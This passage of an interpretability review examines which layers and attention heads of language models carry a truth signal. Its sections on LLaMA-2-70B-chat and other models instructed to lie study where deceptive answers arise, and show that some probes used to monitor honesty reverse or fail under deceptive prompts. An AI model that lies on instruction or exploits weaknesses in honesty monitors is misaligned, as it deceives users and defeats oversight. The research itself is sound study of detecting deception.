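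Sixteen heads may be enough for the optimizer to produce any behaviour. Wang and Veitch therefore picked 24 heads at random and trained a separate edit at each one. At five of these heads, the edit worked about as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

### Why a successful edit is weak evidence

If only a few heads represent truth, editing those heads should work, and equally good edits to other heads should fail. Edits to the selected heads did work, but so did equally good edits to other heads. The successful edits are therefore no reason to prefer the selected heads.

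The model's structure makes this less surprising. Every later layer can read what a head adds to the residual stream, so an optimizer can search for a vector that pushes those layers towards truthful answers and add it through a head that normally does something unrelated. The edit then shows that the head can affect the output, which is true of most heads.

Location still makes some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match the full edit. But if these 24 are representative, around 200 of Alpaca's 1,024 heads would each match it, which is too many for any one of them to be the place where the model represents truth.

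The optimized edit can also use information from outside the chosen heads, because Wang and Veitch confine b to those heads but let a take input from every head in the layer. An edit at a random head might therefore use truth-related information from another head in that layer, with the random head only passing it on.

An earlier experiment without this loophole mostly supports the same conclusion. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) trained a constant vector for each chosen head, so the edit could not respond to other heads. It edited about 3% of the heads in each model and measured multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA.

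| Model | No edit | Random heads | Heads with the best probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% |

Random heads achieved over 90% of the gain in two of the models but only 63% in Llama 2-7B. So Wang and Veitch's result does not depend entirely on the loophole, but random heads are not always as good as selected ones. In Llama 2-13B, heads chosen for a different task gave lower TruthfulQA scores than random heads.

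*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had raised a similar objection about the storage of facts in feed-forward blocks. It points out that researchers often validate a location by editing it and checking that the behaviour changes, but this doesn't show that the location is necessary for the behaviour, or even the best place to edit.

### What remains of the claim about heads

Under the optimized edit, the selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have a special connection to the model's knowledge, as measured by the probabilities it gives to supplied answers, even if they have no special connection to the text it generates, though they say their results are not rigorous evidence for this. The larger advantage in Llama 2-7B also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which fits their suggestion.

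The probe accuracy of 83.3% shows that head 18 of layer 14 carries information that separates true from false answers in TruthfulQA, regardless of what happens when someone edits the head. The critique applies only to the further claim that the model's truthfulness comes from that head.

Wang and Veitch distinguish several meanings of localization. The weakest is that an edit at a location can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows by definition. A stronger meaning is that the location is unique or at least necessary. They argue that monitoring a model's truthfulness through a few heads requires this stronger kind of localization, because changes elsewhere can alter the behaviour. For example, an edit at layer 20 could make the model's next word false without changing what a head at layer 14 had computed for that word.

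Results from other ways of choosing heads are also evidence against a unique set. Zhan and colleagues trained a nonlinear classifier on each head and ranked the heads by how well it separated truthful from untruthful answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their top 48 heads overlapped very little with the 48 that linear probes select. Steering at their heads raised the multiple-choice score from 40.2% to 44.4%, whereas the original ITI lowered it. Their method is therefore better for choosing which heads to steer in that model, but they did not compare their heads with random ones under an optimized edit.

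Hoscilowicz and colleagues improved ITI in LLaMA-2-7B-chat by using nonlinear probes to choose better heads and by using more tokens. They averaged each head's output over the last four tokens when training the probes, and over the last six when computing the shifts. The multiple-choice score rose to 50.2%, compared with 36.4% for ordinary ITI and 33.5% for the unedited model. The score was 43.0% without the nonlinear probes and 40.8% without the additional tokens. The last token of an answer therefore seems not to capture everything a head contributes.

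### Edits, swaps and removals

The critique applies most directly to optimized edits, because an optimizer can give a head outputs that the model would never produce. It applies less to simpler steering, such as ITI or adding a truth direction at the full stop. Those vectors come from the model's own activations, and steering most random heads with them does fail. But the results of comparing two locations then depend partly on how well the experimenter estimated the direction at each.

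Swapping in activations from another run avoids both problems. The model produced the new vector itself, for a different input, and no optimizer adjusted it to get the desired result. If the swap changes the answer, the head's ordinary output must contain a difference that later layers respond to. Wang and Veitch's experiment therefore does not undermine the results from patching activations at the full stop in LLaMA-2, or those that link 46 heads in LLaMA-2-70B-chat to instructed lying.

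This protection weakens as experimenters have more freedom to choose what they swap. Wang and Veitch cite research showing that patching a vector only along chosen directions can work through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, which gives a false impression of what those directions do.

Removing a head is another test that involves no optimized vector. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) ranks heads by probe accuracy, then tests candidates by removing them and keeps only those whose removal lowers the behaviour score. This gives some evidence that the model uses the heads it keeps, although removing a head can also damage unrelated processing. *COMPASS* (2026) keeps ITI's formula for the shift but replaces probe accuracy with an attribution score, which estimates how much each head contributes to the result.

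### Heads shared by related models

Choi and colleagues tested whether the same heads stand out after a model has had further training. They measured a narrower property than Li and colleagues did: whether an answer is true to the context the model has received. In an example from one of their datasets, a text mentions a tall tree in front of a train, but the matching image shows no such tree. Answering "yes" to a question about the tree counts as true for a model given the text and false for a model given the image.

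They gave each model a context, a question and an answer, and trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last answer token. They used the probe's validation accuracy as the head's score, then compared each head's score across models. Developers built LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which also process images, from the language model Vicuna-7B. They have built similar models from Qwen2.5.

The correlation between a base model's scores and those of its descendants was 0.77 to 0.98 when the data for both models were comparable. In the Vicuna family, it was 0.51 to 0.64 when the datasets differed. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04 to 0.08.

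The high correlations within families are plausible, because further training barely changed the heads' weights. On the measure Choi and colleagues used, the weights differed by about 0.03 on average between Vicuna and its descendants, and by 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

The low correlation with Mistral is harder to interpret because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, which makes their order arbitrary. Head 18 in one model has no particular relation to head 18 in a model trained separately, so both models could have equally specialized heads under different numbers. Choi and colleagues found some support for this when they rotated one model's probes to match the other's, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31. But they fitted the rotation to the second model's own probes, so some increase was to be expected.

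None of these correlations involve an edit, so Wang and Veitch's critique doesn't affect them. They show that certain heads continue to carry the information after further training. The critique does matter for the second part of the study, in which Choi and colleagues multiply each head's output by

gate = 1 + λ · normalized score

Amplifying the heads with high scores raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 87.7% to 88.3% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image, but lowered LLaVA-1.5's from 86.9% to 86.7%. The effect on image descriptions was larger. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 23.0% to 17.4%.

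Choi and colleagues included a random control on POPE, where random gates lowered accuracy to 87.1% and 86.1%. But these gates ranged from 0 to 2, so they disturbed the model much more than the real gates, which ranged from 1 to 1.2 or 1.3 in this test. Shuffling the real gates among the heads would have been a fairer control. They also did not try optimized edits at random heads, so the gating results do not resolve the critique.

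### True and false heads in a reasoning task

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (first released in December 2024), began by examining how the model computes its answers instead of using probes. They gave Vicuna-33B short puzzles, such as one that describes Sarah as slow, Donna as rational and Steven as selfless, then asks whether it follows that Steven is altruistic. They traced the answer back through the network with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each activation.

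The trace led to two "True heads" and two "False heads" in layers 14 and 15 of 60, a relative depth of about 0.25. At "altruistic", a True head attends strongly to "Steven" if the earlier sentences support the pairing, and a False head does so if they contradict it. Ni and colleagues measured this attention weight, whereas Li and colleagues had probed head outputs.

To test the heads, they forced the True heads to attend in this way and knocked out the False heads when the right answer was "yes", and did the reverse when it was "no". Accuracy on three tasks rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B, using each model's own True and False heads. They also activated the False heads for "yes" and the True heads for "no" on 330 questions that Vicuna-33B had answered correctly. This reversed 131 of the answers, cutting accuracy to 60%.

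These heads clearly influence the verdict, but most answers did not change after the reversal, so the model must also reach it in other ways. The rise in accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the experimenters used the right answer to choose which heads to activate.

Wang and Veitch's critique applies less strongly to this study, because attribution patching compares the model's own activations, and forcing a head to attend to a particular word leaves much less freedom than training a vector. But Ni and colleagues report no comparison with random heads, so forcing other heads in the same layers might also change many answers.

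They also tested whether the four heads respond to truth outside the puzzles. A small classifier using only the four attention weights from Vicuna-33B reached 87% on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It averaged 86% on four of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, including cities and Spanish vocabulary. When asked directly, Vicuna-33B scored 97% on SNLI and 90% on the four datasets.

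This is a strong result for only four numbers, although a comparison with four random heads would again have been useful. Ni and colleagues left out Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, saying that these require logical operations beyond the scope of their analysis. Without negated statements, the test can't distinguish truth from close association. The circuit they traced compares pairings, so these heads may well detect matches instead of truth.

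## Layers and heads involved when a model is told to lie: LLaMA-2-70B-chat

When a model honestly answers "True" or "False", its answer normally matches the truth of the statement, so a probe could be detecting either one. An instruction to lie separates the two, because the model then has to answer "False" to a true statement. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) used such instructions in *Localizing Lying in Llama* to look for the layers of LLaMA-2-70B-chat that estimate truth and those that turn the estimate into a wrong answer. The model has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

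### Getting the model to lie

A wrong answer is a lie only if the model could have given the right one, so Campbell and colleagues took Azaria and Mitchell's sentences on six topics and kept those that the smaller LLaMA-2-7B-chat judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. Each prompt first told the model to answer either honestly or falsely, then asked whether a statement was true. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next word would be the verdict.

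Without this scripted opening, the lying model was biased towards "False", because it tended to put filler words before "True". With the opening, the best lying prompts often brought accuracy below 5%, while honest prompts could exceed 95%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a model that is nearly always wrong must have information about which statements are true. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7B and 13B models.

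### Probes that reverse after layer 23

Campbell and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last token before the verdict, using the statement's actual truth as the label. They trained one set of probes on honest runs and another on lying runs, then tested each set on the other kind. In the early-middle layers, many probes transferred well, some with about 90% accuracy, and the two sets had similar directions. Past about layer 23, a relative depth of 0.29, the two sets' directions became nearly opposite. Many probes' accuracy fell to as low as 10%, which means they labeled most true statements false and most false statements true.

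Campbell and colleagues suggest that, when told to lie, the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates this estimate in layers 19 to 23. In a separate test, they erased all linearly readable truth information from the last 15 token positions, five layers at a time. Accuracy changed most when they erased it from layers 19 to 23 and from layers 25 to 29.

### Copying honest activations into a lying run

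In the patching experiment, Campbell and colleagues gave the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. They copied the attention head outputs at the last 25 token positions from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers about scientific facts from 2% to 63%.

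To find the heads responsible, they repeated the patch 320 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 320 heads in these layers. Accuracy on 50 statements fell when they left out any of 46 heads, which make up 0.9% of all heads in the model. Patching only these 46 gave 83% accuracy on the full set of scientific facts, more than patching all 320, possibly because some of the other heads counteract the change. The search was quite coarse, since one changed answer among the 50 statements was enough to select a head. The full set also includes the 50 statements used to select the heads, so the other topics are a better test.

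| Topic | Honest | Lying | Lying, 46 heads patched | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 86% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 81% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 72% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 69% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 62% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 33% |

The last column is the gain from patching divided by the difference between honest and lying accuracy. The patched model still gave mostly wrong answers about elements and inventions. For elements, this is partly because the honest model was right only 65% of the time.

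The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With another scripted opening and an instruction to answer "in a lying manner", patching the same heads gave 89% to 99% on all six topics. With an instruction to answer "in an inaccurate manner", patching them gave only 44% on scientific facts and 30% on companies. So the 46 heads matter under several prompts, but they don't control lying in general. Campbell and colleagues don't report a comparison with 46 random heads, though their patches are not the optimized edits that Wang and Veitch criticize.

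### What a patch over 25 positions can localize

The two runs in Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment used different statements. In this experiment only the instruction differs, so the patch may work by removing the effect of the order to lie. The 46 heads could be carrying that order to later positions, with the negation happening elsewhere. The experiment shows that layers 19 to 23 affect whether the model follows the instruction, but not that they negate a truth value.

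Patching 25 positions at once also can't show which tokens matter. Campbell and colleagues give some indication by varying the number of positions.

| Positions patched | Scientific facts | Cities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 8.8% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% | 49.1% | 24.8% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% | 49.1% | 24.8% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% | 65.2% | 43.4% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
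| Last 25 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 72.1% |

The scripted opening is about a dozen tokens long, so the last 10 positions probably all fall within it. Much of the effect appears only when the patch extends back to the start of the reply, the marker that ends the user's turn and the end of the statement. The last position alone contributes very little, although the probes reversed there. The reversal may therefore depend on what the model computed at earlier tokens, or on heads outside the 46.

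In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) located the relevant tokens more precisely in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" The model often told the truth when they removed feed-forward outputs in roughly the first 15 of its 32 layers at the fixed formatting tokens between the question and the reply. By blocking attention, they found that information about the subject of the question reaches these tokens around layer 10, and information about the order to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12. This information then moves to the last token around layer 13. Honest prompts did not show this pattern.

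This fits the gain in LLaMA-2 from patching beyond the last 10 positions, since the formatting tokens begin roughly there. But a question about a capital has many possible wrong answers, so the model can't lie just by negating a truth value.

### A changed judgement or a planned answer

Another possible explanation for the reversed probes is that they learned to read the model's planned answer, since "this statement is true" and "the answer will be True" always go together in the honest runs used for training. In lying runs the planned answer is the opposite, so such a probe would be wrong nearly every time, even if the same vector still contained the model's estimate of the truth. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal could concern truth, intention or the answer tokens.

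They also measured how much each layer's attention output directly raises the score of the right answer word relative to the wrong one. Layers before 40 contributed almost nothing, and most of the contribution came from layers 45 to 75. The vectors at layer 23 therefore probably don't yet encode the word "True" or "False" in a form ready for output, though the answer could already be determined by then and stored in another form.

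Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game to separate these possibilities. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. The model answers with a letter, such as L for 0 or K for 1, and the letters change on every trial. A probe therefore can't predict the bit from the letter the model is about to write.

Probes trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.019 on conversations with rivals in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.015 in Gemma-2-9B, both at the final layer and with the models instructed to deceive. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable where the ally-only probes reversed. The ally-only probes were probably detecting the answer the model had chosen, independently of the letter that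 expressed it. If LLaMA-2-70B-chat works the same way, it keeps its estimate of the truth and adds a representation of the answer it will give.

The comparison with LLaMA-2 is limited because the prompt states the bit outright, so the second set of probes may have detected a copy of it instead of a judgement. In a harder version, Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, though the model deceived rivals less reliably in this version.

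Jayabahu also found that the reversal can depend on the wording of the prompt used to train the probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that differed only in that wording were both perfect on honest trials, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same deceptive trials. A reversed probe is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has reversed anything.

A similar reversal occurs in a task that doesn't involve lying. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, then asked which side the plant is on for Alice or for Bob. The direction separating left from right turned almost as far between the two questions as the truth direction does between honest and lying prompts. This suggests that the reversal occurs in many tasks whose answer is the opposite of something the model has read.

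A planned verdict may not explain everything, however. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) pairs true and false statements with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth do poorly on these statements, even though the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict on them.

### Models that repeat wrong examples

Campbell and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). Halawi and colleagues gave 11 models up to 40 examples of a text classification task, all with wrong labels, followed by a new text to classify. They passed the vectors from intermediate layers straight to the output layer to see which label the model would have output if it had stopped there.

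In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. The two cases diverged sharply at what the researchers call critical layers, which were layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, 13 to 14 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. After wrong examples, GPT-J classified 48% of texts correctly without the layers after the 16th, but only 37% with all its layers.

Part of the cause was a set of late attention heads that attend to earlier, similar examples and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads in GPT-J closed an average of 39% of the gap between right and wrong examples, while removing five random heads barely reduced it.

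In both studies, the models process honest and misleading prompts similarly in early layers and differently in later ones. But the heads in GPT-J copy a wrong label that is already in the prompt, which requires no negation. A model told to lie about a single statement has no wrong label to copy, so the similar pattern across layers is little evidence that the two behaviours share a mechanism.

### The same layers in newer models

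*Representations in Motion* is the closest later test of the probe results. Yang and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, once with an honest prompt and once with each of 156 lying prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the honest and lying directions were nearly parallel until about layer 9 of 32, then became perpendicular and finally almost opposite. The cosine between them fell by an average of 1.45 out of a possible 2, far more than with shuffled labels (p < 0.0001).

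They report the same for prompts that ask the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion. The average fall for these prompts was 1.16, but shuffled labels often produced falls as large (p = 0.63), so this part of the finding is doubtful.

Yang and colleagues also copied head outputs from lying runs into honest ones. A few heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, shifted both the answer and the truth direction, while equal numbers of random heads had almost no effect. The general pattern therefore holds in a newer model, but at a greater relative depth (0.41 to 0.47, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for layers 19 to 23 in LLaMA-2-70B-chat). The researchers conclude only that the reversal and the lying have a common cause.

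The LessWrong post *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* describes the same turn in Llama-2-7B-chat between about layers 13 and 19. In Qwen-1.8B-chat, the two directions stayed almost parallel through the final layer, and the model never lied when told to. This fits both explanations, because a model that ignores the instruction to lie neither negates its judgement nor plans a false answer.

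Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Probes at the last token before the answer predicted the verdict the model was supposed to give, and worked best near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains and that later layers change which word the model selects.

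Their probes don't test this directly, because each instruction had its own set. Under the deceptive instruction, the required verdict is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the weights of a probe for truth gives a probe for the verdict. The peaks show where truth or the planned verdict is easiest to read, but not where the model converts truth into the verdict.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the average features under truthful and deceptive instructions differed most in layers 10 to 16, close to where Yang and colleagues found the important heads. But the averages included both true and false statements, and in a balanced dataset, simply swapping their representations would leave the average unchanged. The shift therefore probably reflects the instruction more than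 a reversal in how the model represents truth. Long and colleagues did no patching, so their results don't show which of these layers cause the lie.

The heads involved may not be specific to lying. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked heads by how much their outputs changed when a model was told to lie, and again when a user expressed a false belief. In seven models, 25% to 74% of the top heads appeared in both lists, compared with about one head expected by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey disabled the heads that ranked highly both for judging facts and for responding to false beliefs. The model then agreed with users' false beliefs 81% of the time instead of 28%, while its accuracy on factual statements stayed at about 70%. These heads affect whether the model contradicts a user, but the model can still judge facts without them.

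## How a truth signal arises in a one-layer transformer

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why a network trained only to predict the next token would compute whether a statement is true, which the experiments on layers, tokens and heads do not explain. They test it in a transformer small enough to work through by hand.

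### Why judging one claim helps to predict the next

Under the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the moon landing claim as false can therefore better predict what comes next.

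As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues counted labels in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of articles in which annotators marked whether each event mentioned is factual. Of the 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% were false. If false events were scattered at random, both events in a pair would be false 0.044% of the time. For pairs from the same article, both were false 0.090% of the time, about twice as often. This evidence is weak because such labels usually record whether the text presents an event as having happened. In "The army did not attack", the attack would be labeled false even if the sentence is true, so the count may only show that denials tend to appear in the same articles.

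### The toy language and the network

Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as countries, and y and y′ are attributes, such as capitals. Every subject x has one right attribute, written g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are right. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random from all the attributes. True and false examples do not differ in style or vocabulary, so a network can only distinguish them by checking whether y is the right attribute for x.

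Suppose a network has already learned every fact. If y is right, it should put all its probability for y′ on g(x′). If y is wrong, it should spread its probability evenly over the attributes. A network that ignores y has to compromise and give g(x′) a probability of about ρ every time. When there are many attributes, the average cost of this compromise is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit per example at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. The incentive to judge y is therefore small, but not zero, when nearly all text is true.

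The network has one attention layer with a single head, followed by normalization, and no feed-forward block. In the version that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse mathematically, the head gives equal weight to every token so far. At position t the network computes

v = e(t) + p(t) + average over s ≤ t of W · (e(s) + p(s))

Here e is a token's embedding, p marks the position, and W is a matrix that the head learns. The vector v has a separate entry for each token and each position, plus a group of entries, u, for the next-token scores. Normalization divides v by its length before the network reads the scores from u.

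Leaving aside some terms for the positions, training produces a W that works like this:

W · e(x) = −α · e(x) + β · u(g(x))

W · e(y) = α · e(g⁻¹(y)) − β · u(y)

α and β are positive, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. A subject raises the score of its correct attribute and subtracts its own embedding. An attribute adds its subject's embedding and lowers its own score.

### France, Paris, Japan

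This example uses three countries and their capitals: France and Paris, Peru and Lima, and Japan and Tokyo. α and β are both 3, so each term has size 1 after the head averages over three tokens. The input is either "France Paris Japan" or "France Lima Japan", and the network predicts the next token. The first two tokens contribute as follows.

| Entry | From France | From Paris | Total if true | From Lima | Total if false |
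|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (embedding) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Peru (embedding) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris (score) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Lima (score) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In one part of the vector, all entries cancel if the capital is right, and four remain if it is wrong. The rest of the vector is the same in both cases. The embedding of Japan cancels against what the head subtracts, which leaves 1 in the score for Tokyo and 1 in the entry that marks the position.

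The true vector therefore has two entries of size 1 and a length of √2, or about 1.41. The false vector has six such entries and a length of √6, or about 2.45. Normalization divides each vector by its length. The network then multiplies the scores by a fixed number (√15 here, because the vector has 15 entries) and converts them into probabilities.

| | After "France Paris Japan" | After "France Lima Japan" |
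|---|---|---|
| Position entry | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score for Tokyo | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score for Paris | 0 | 0.41 |
| Probability of Tokyo | 76% | 38% |
| Probability of Paris | 5% | 38% |

The wrong capital makes the vector longer, which lowers the score for Tokyo and halves the network's confidence. Ideally, every attribute would be equally likely after a false pair, but here Paris ties with Tokyo. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this tie is a general feature of the solution, so the right attribute never leads its closest rival after a false pair.

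After normalization, a linear probe can read truth from the position entry alone. In this example, a threshold of 0.6 classifies every combination of countries and capitals correctly. Before normalization, that entry is always 1, and no linear probe on the full vector works either. The true pairs France–Paris and Peru–Lima and the false pairs France–Lima and Peru–Paris, each followed by Japan, show why. Each unnormalized vector is the sum of a country part and a capital part, so the two true vectors have the same sum as the two false ones. A linear probe's scores for the true pairs must therefore have the same sum as its scores for the false pairs, which is impossible if both true scores are above the threshold and both false scores are below it.

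A statement about a country's capital is true only if the capital matches the country, but equal-weight attention can only add the separate contributions of the two words. Normalization provides the nonlinear step needed to compare them. In a full transformer, a feed-forward block or attention weights that depend on the words could provide this step instead.

### Facts before truth

The network learns to look up facts before it encodes truth. The part of W that links a subject to its attribute forms early in training. The subtractions form next, and the link from an attribute back to its subject forms last.

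Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a version in which every part could change, including the embeddings and attention weights, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches it predicted over 99% of the attributes in true examples, but it predicted the right attribute just as confidently in false ones. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network's predictions became less confident after a wrong attribute. As in the worked example, probes succeeded only after normalization.

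Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed the signal but did not prevent it. At ρ = 1 the signal never formed, because the network learned to attend only to x′. This fits the hypothesis, since earlier tokens don't help when everything is true. But when the researchers fixed the attention weights to be equal, the signal formed even at ρ = 1. Co-occurring falsehoods can't explain this result. The network was probably learning to cancel the noise that x and y add to the vector, which produced a truth signal as a by-product.

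The same order appeared in small transformers with feed-forward blocks, which the researchers trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. The order is much less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each snapshot a factual statement after a context that was either entirely true or entirely false. The uncertainty gap in the table, measured as entropy, is how much more uncertain the model was about the last word after a false context than after a true one. The probe classified the contexts as true or false.

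| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Uncertainty gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

For most of Pythia's training, recall and the truth signal grew together. Only the last part of training somewhat resembles the toy network's, with recall levelling off while the uncertainty gap kept widening. The researchers also found no evidence that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The toy network shows that training on prediction alone can produce a linear truth signal, but large models probably compute theirs differently.

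Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on the behaviour of Llama-3-8B, using sentences about the languages people speak. The model gave the right language a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction at layer 11 raised the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences. The hypothesis predicts both results, but other explanations would too. A model that imitates the pattern of its examples would also do worse after false ones, and a vector that made the model more confident in what it recalls would also raise the probability of the right answer.

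### What the toy network implies about token position

As in larger transformers, no truth signal can exist before the attribute y. The signal becomes useful at x′, where the network has to predict y′. Where the signal appears between these two tokens depends on the number of layers.

In the fully trained one-layer network, probes had an AUROC of 0.91 at x′ but only 0.57 at y. The network does not have to compute truth at y, since x′ can attend to x and y directly. With three layers, four of five training runs produced a different solution, in which the first layer computed truth at y and the second copied it to x′. Marks and Tegmark proposed a similar process in LLaMA-2, in which the model computes whether a statement is true at the full stop and later tokens use the result. However, the toy language has no punctuation, so these results give no reason to expect the signal at the full stop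 more than at the last word.

### How larger models recall the right attribute

A model needs access to the correct attribute to judge a claim as the toy network does. Research on factual recall has traced how models retrieve this attribute when they complete a sentence.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored one activation at a time. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the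 end of the prompt.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports similar results for GPT-J, although attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the subject's last token, probably because attention joins the parts of a name. The maps are somewhat imprecise about which layers matter, because researchers usually restore the feed-forward output of several neighbouring layers together. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* restores five by default.

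Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the steps in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using facts the models completed correctly. For "Beats Music is owned by", the process goes roughly as follows:

1. Early feed-forward blocks enrich the vector at "Music" with many facts about the company. When the researchers projected such vectors onto the vocabulary, close to half of the 50 top words were related to the subject. Cancelling early feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%.
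2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
3. In the middle and upper layers, the last token attends to the subject and extracts the matching attribute, "Apple". Blocking attention to the subject here lowered the probability by up to 60%.

Attention performs most of the extraction. In GPT-2, the top word in some layer's attention output matched the final answer for 68% of prompts, compared with 31% for feed-forward blocks. In 30% of these cases, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute. Those weights play a similar role to W in the toy network, which has to store its facts in attention because it has no feed-forward block.

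These studies end at the word before the attribute, so they do not show how a model compares the attribute it recalls with the one in the statement. The heads that extract attributes in GPT-2 are mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48, a relative depth of 0.5 to 0.94. In LLaMA-2-13B, swaps around the full stop changed the verdict at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.35. If recall happens at similar relative depths in both models, a truth judgement can't depend on the model first completing the sentence in the ordinary way. The model more likely compares the stated attribute directly with the enriched subject. Nobody has traced both recall and truth judgement in the same model, so this is only an inference.

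### Attention and feed-forward blocks at the full stop

In July 2026, Vicidomini examined which components supply the truth signal at the full stop. He used sentence pairs from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset and split each layer's update into its attention and feed-forward parts. In all 14 models, the best layer's attention output separated true from false statements better than its feed-forward output did. In Gemma-2-2b, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.90 on the attention output, 0.82 on the feed-forward output and 0.78 on the full residual stream.

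Some advantage for attention is inevitable at this position, since only attention can bring information about the statement to the full stop.

The effect of feed-forward blocks is harder to measure. Vicidomini initially found that they push statements towards the correct side at the best layer and towards the wrong side one layer later, but this result depended on where he had fitted the truth direction. A direction fitted after a block has written its output partly reflects that output, which makes the block appear to help, so he refitted the direction just before the feed-forward block. Along this new direction in Llama-3.2-3B, attention moved true and false statements apart by 1.63 standard deviations, while the feed-forward block moved them closer together by 1.43.

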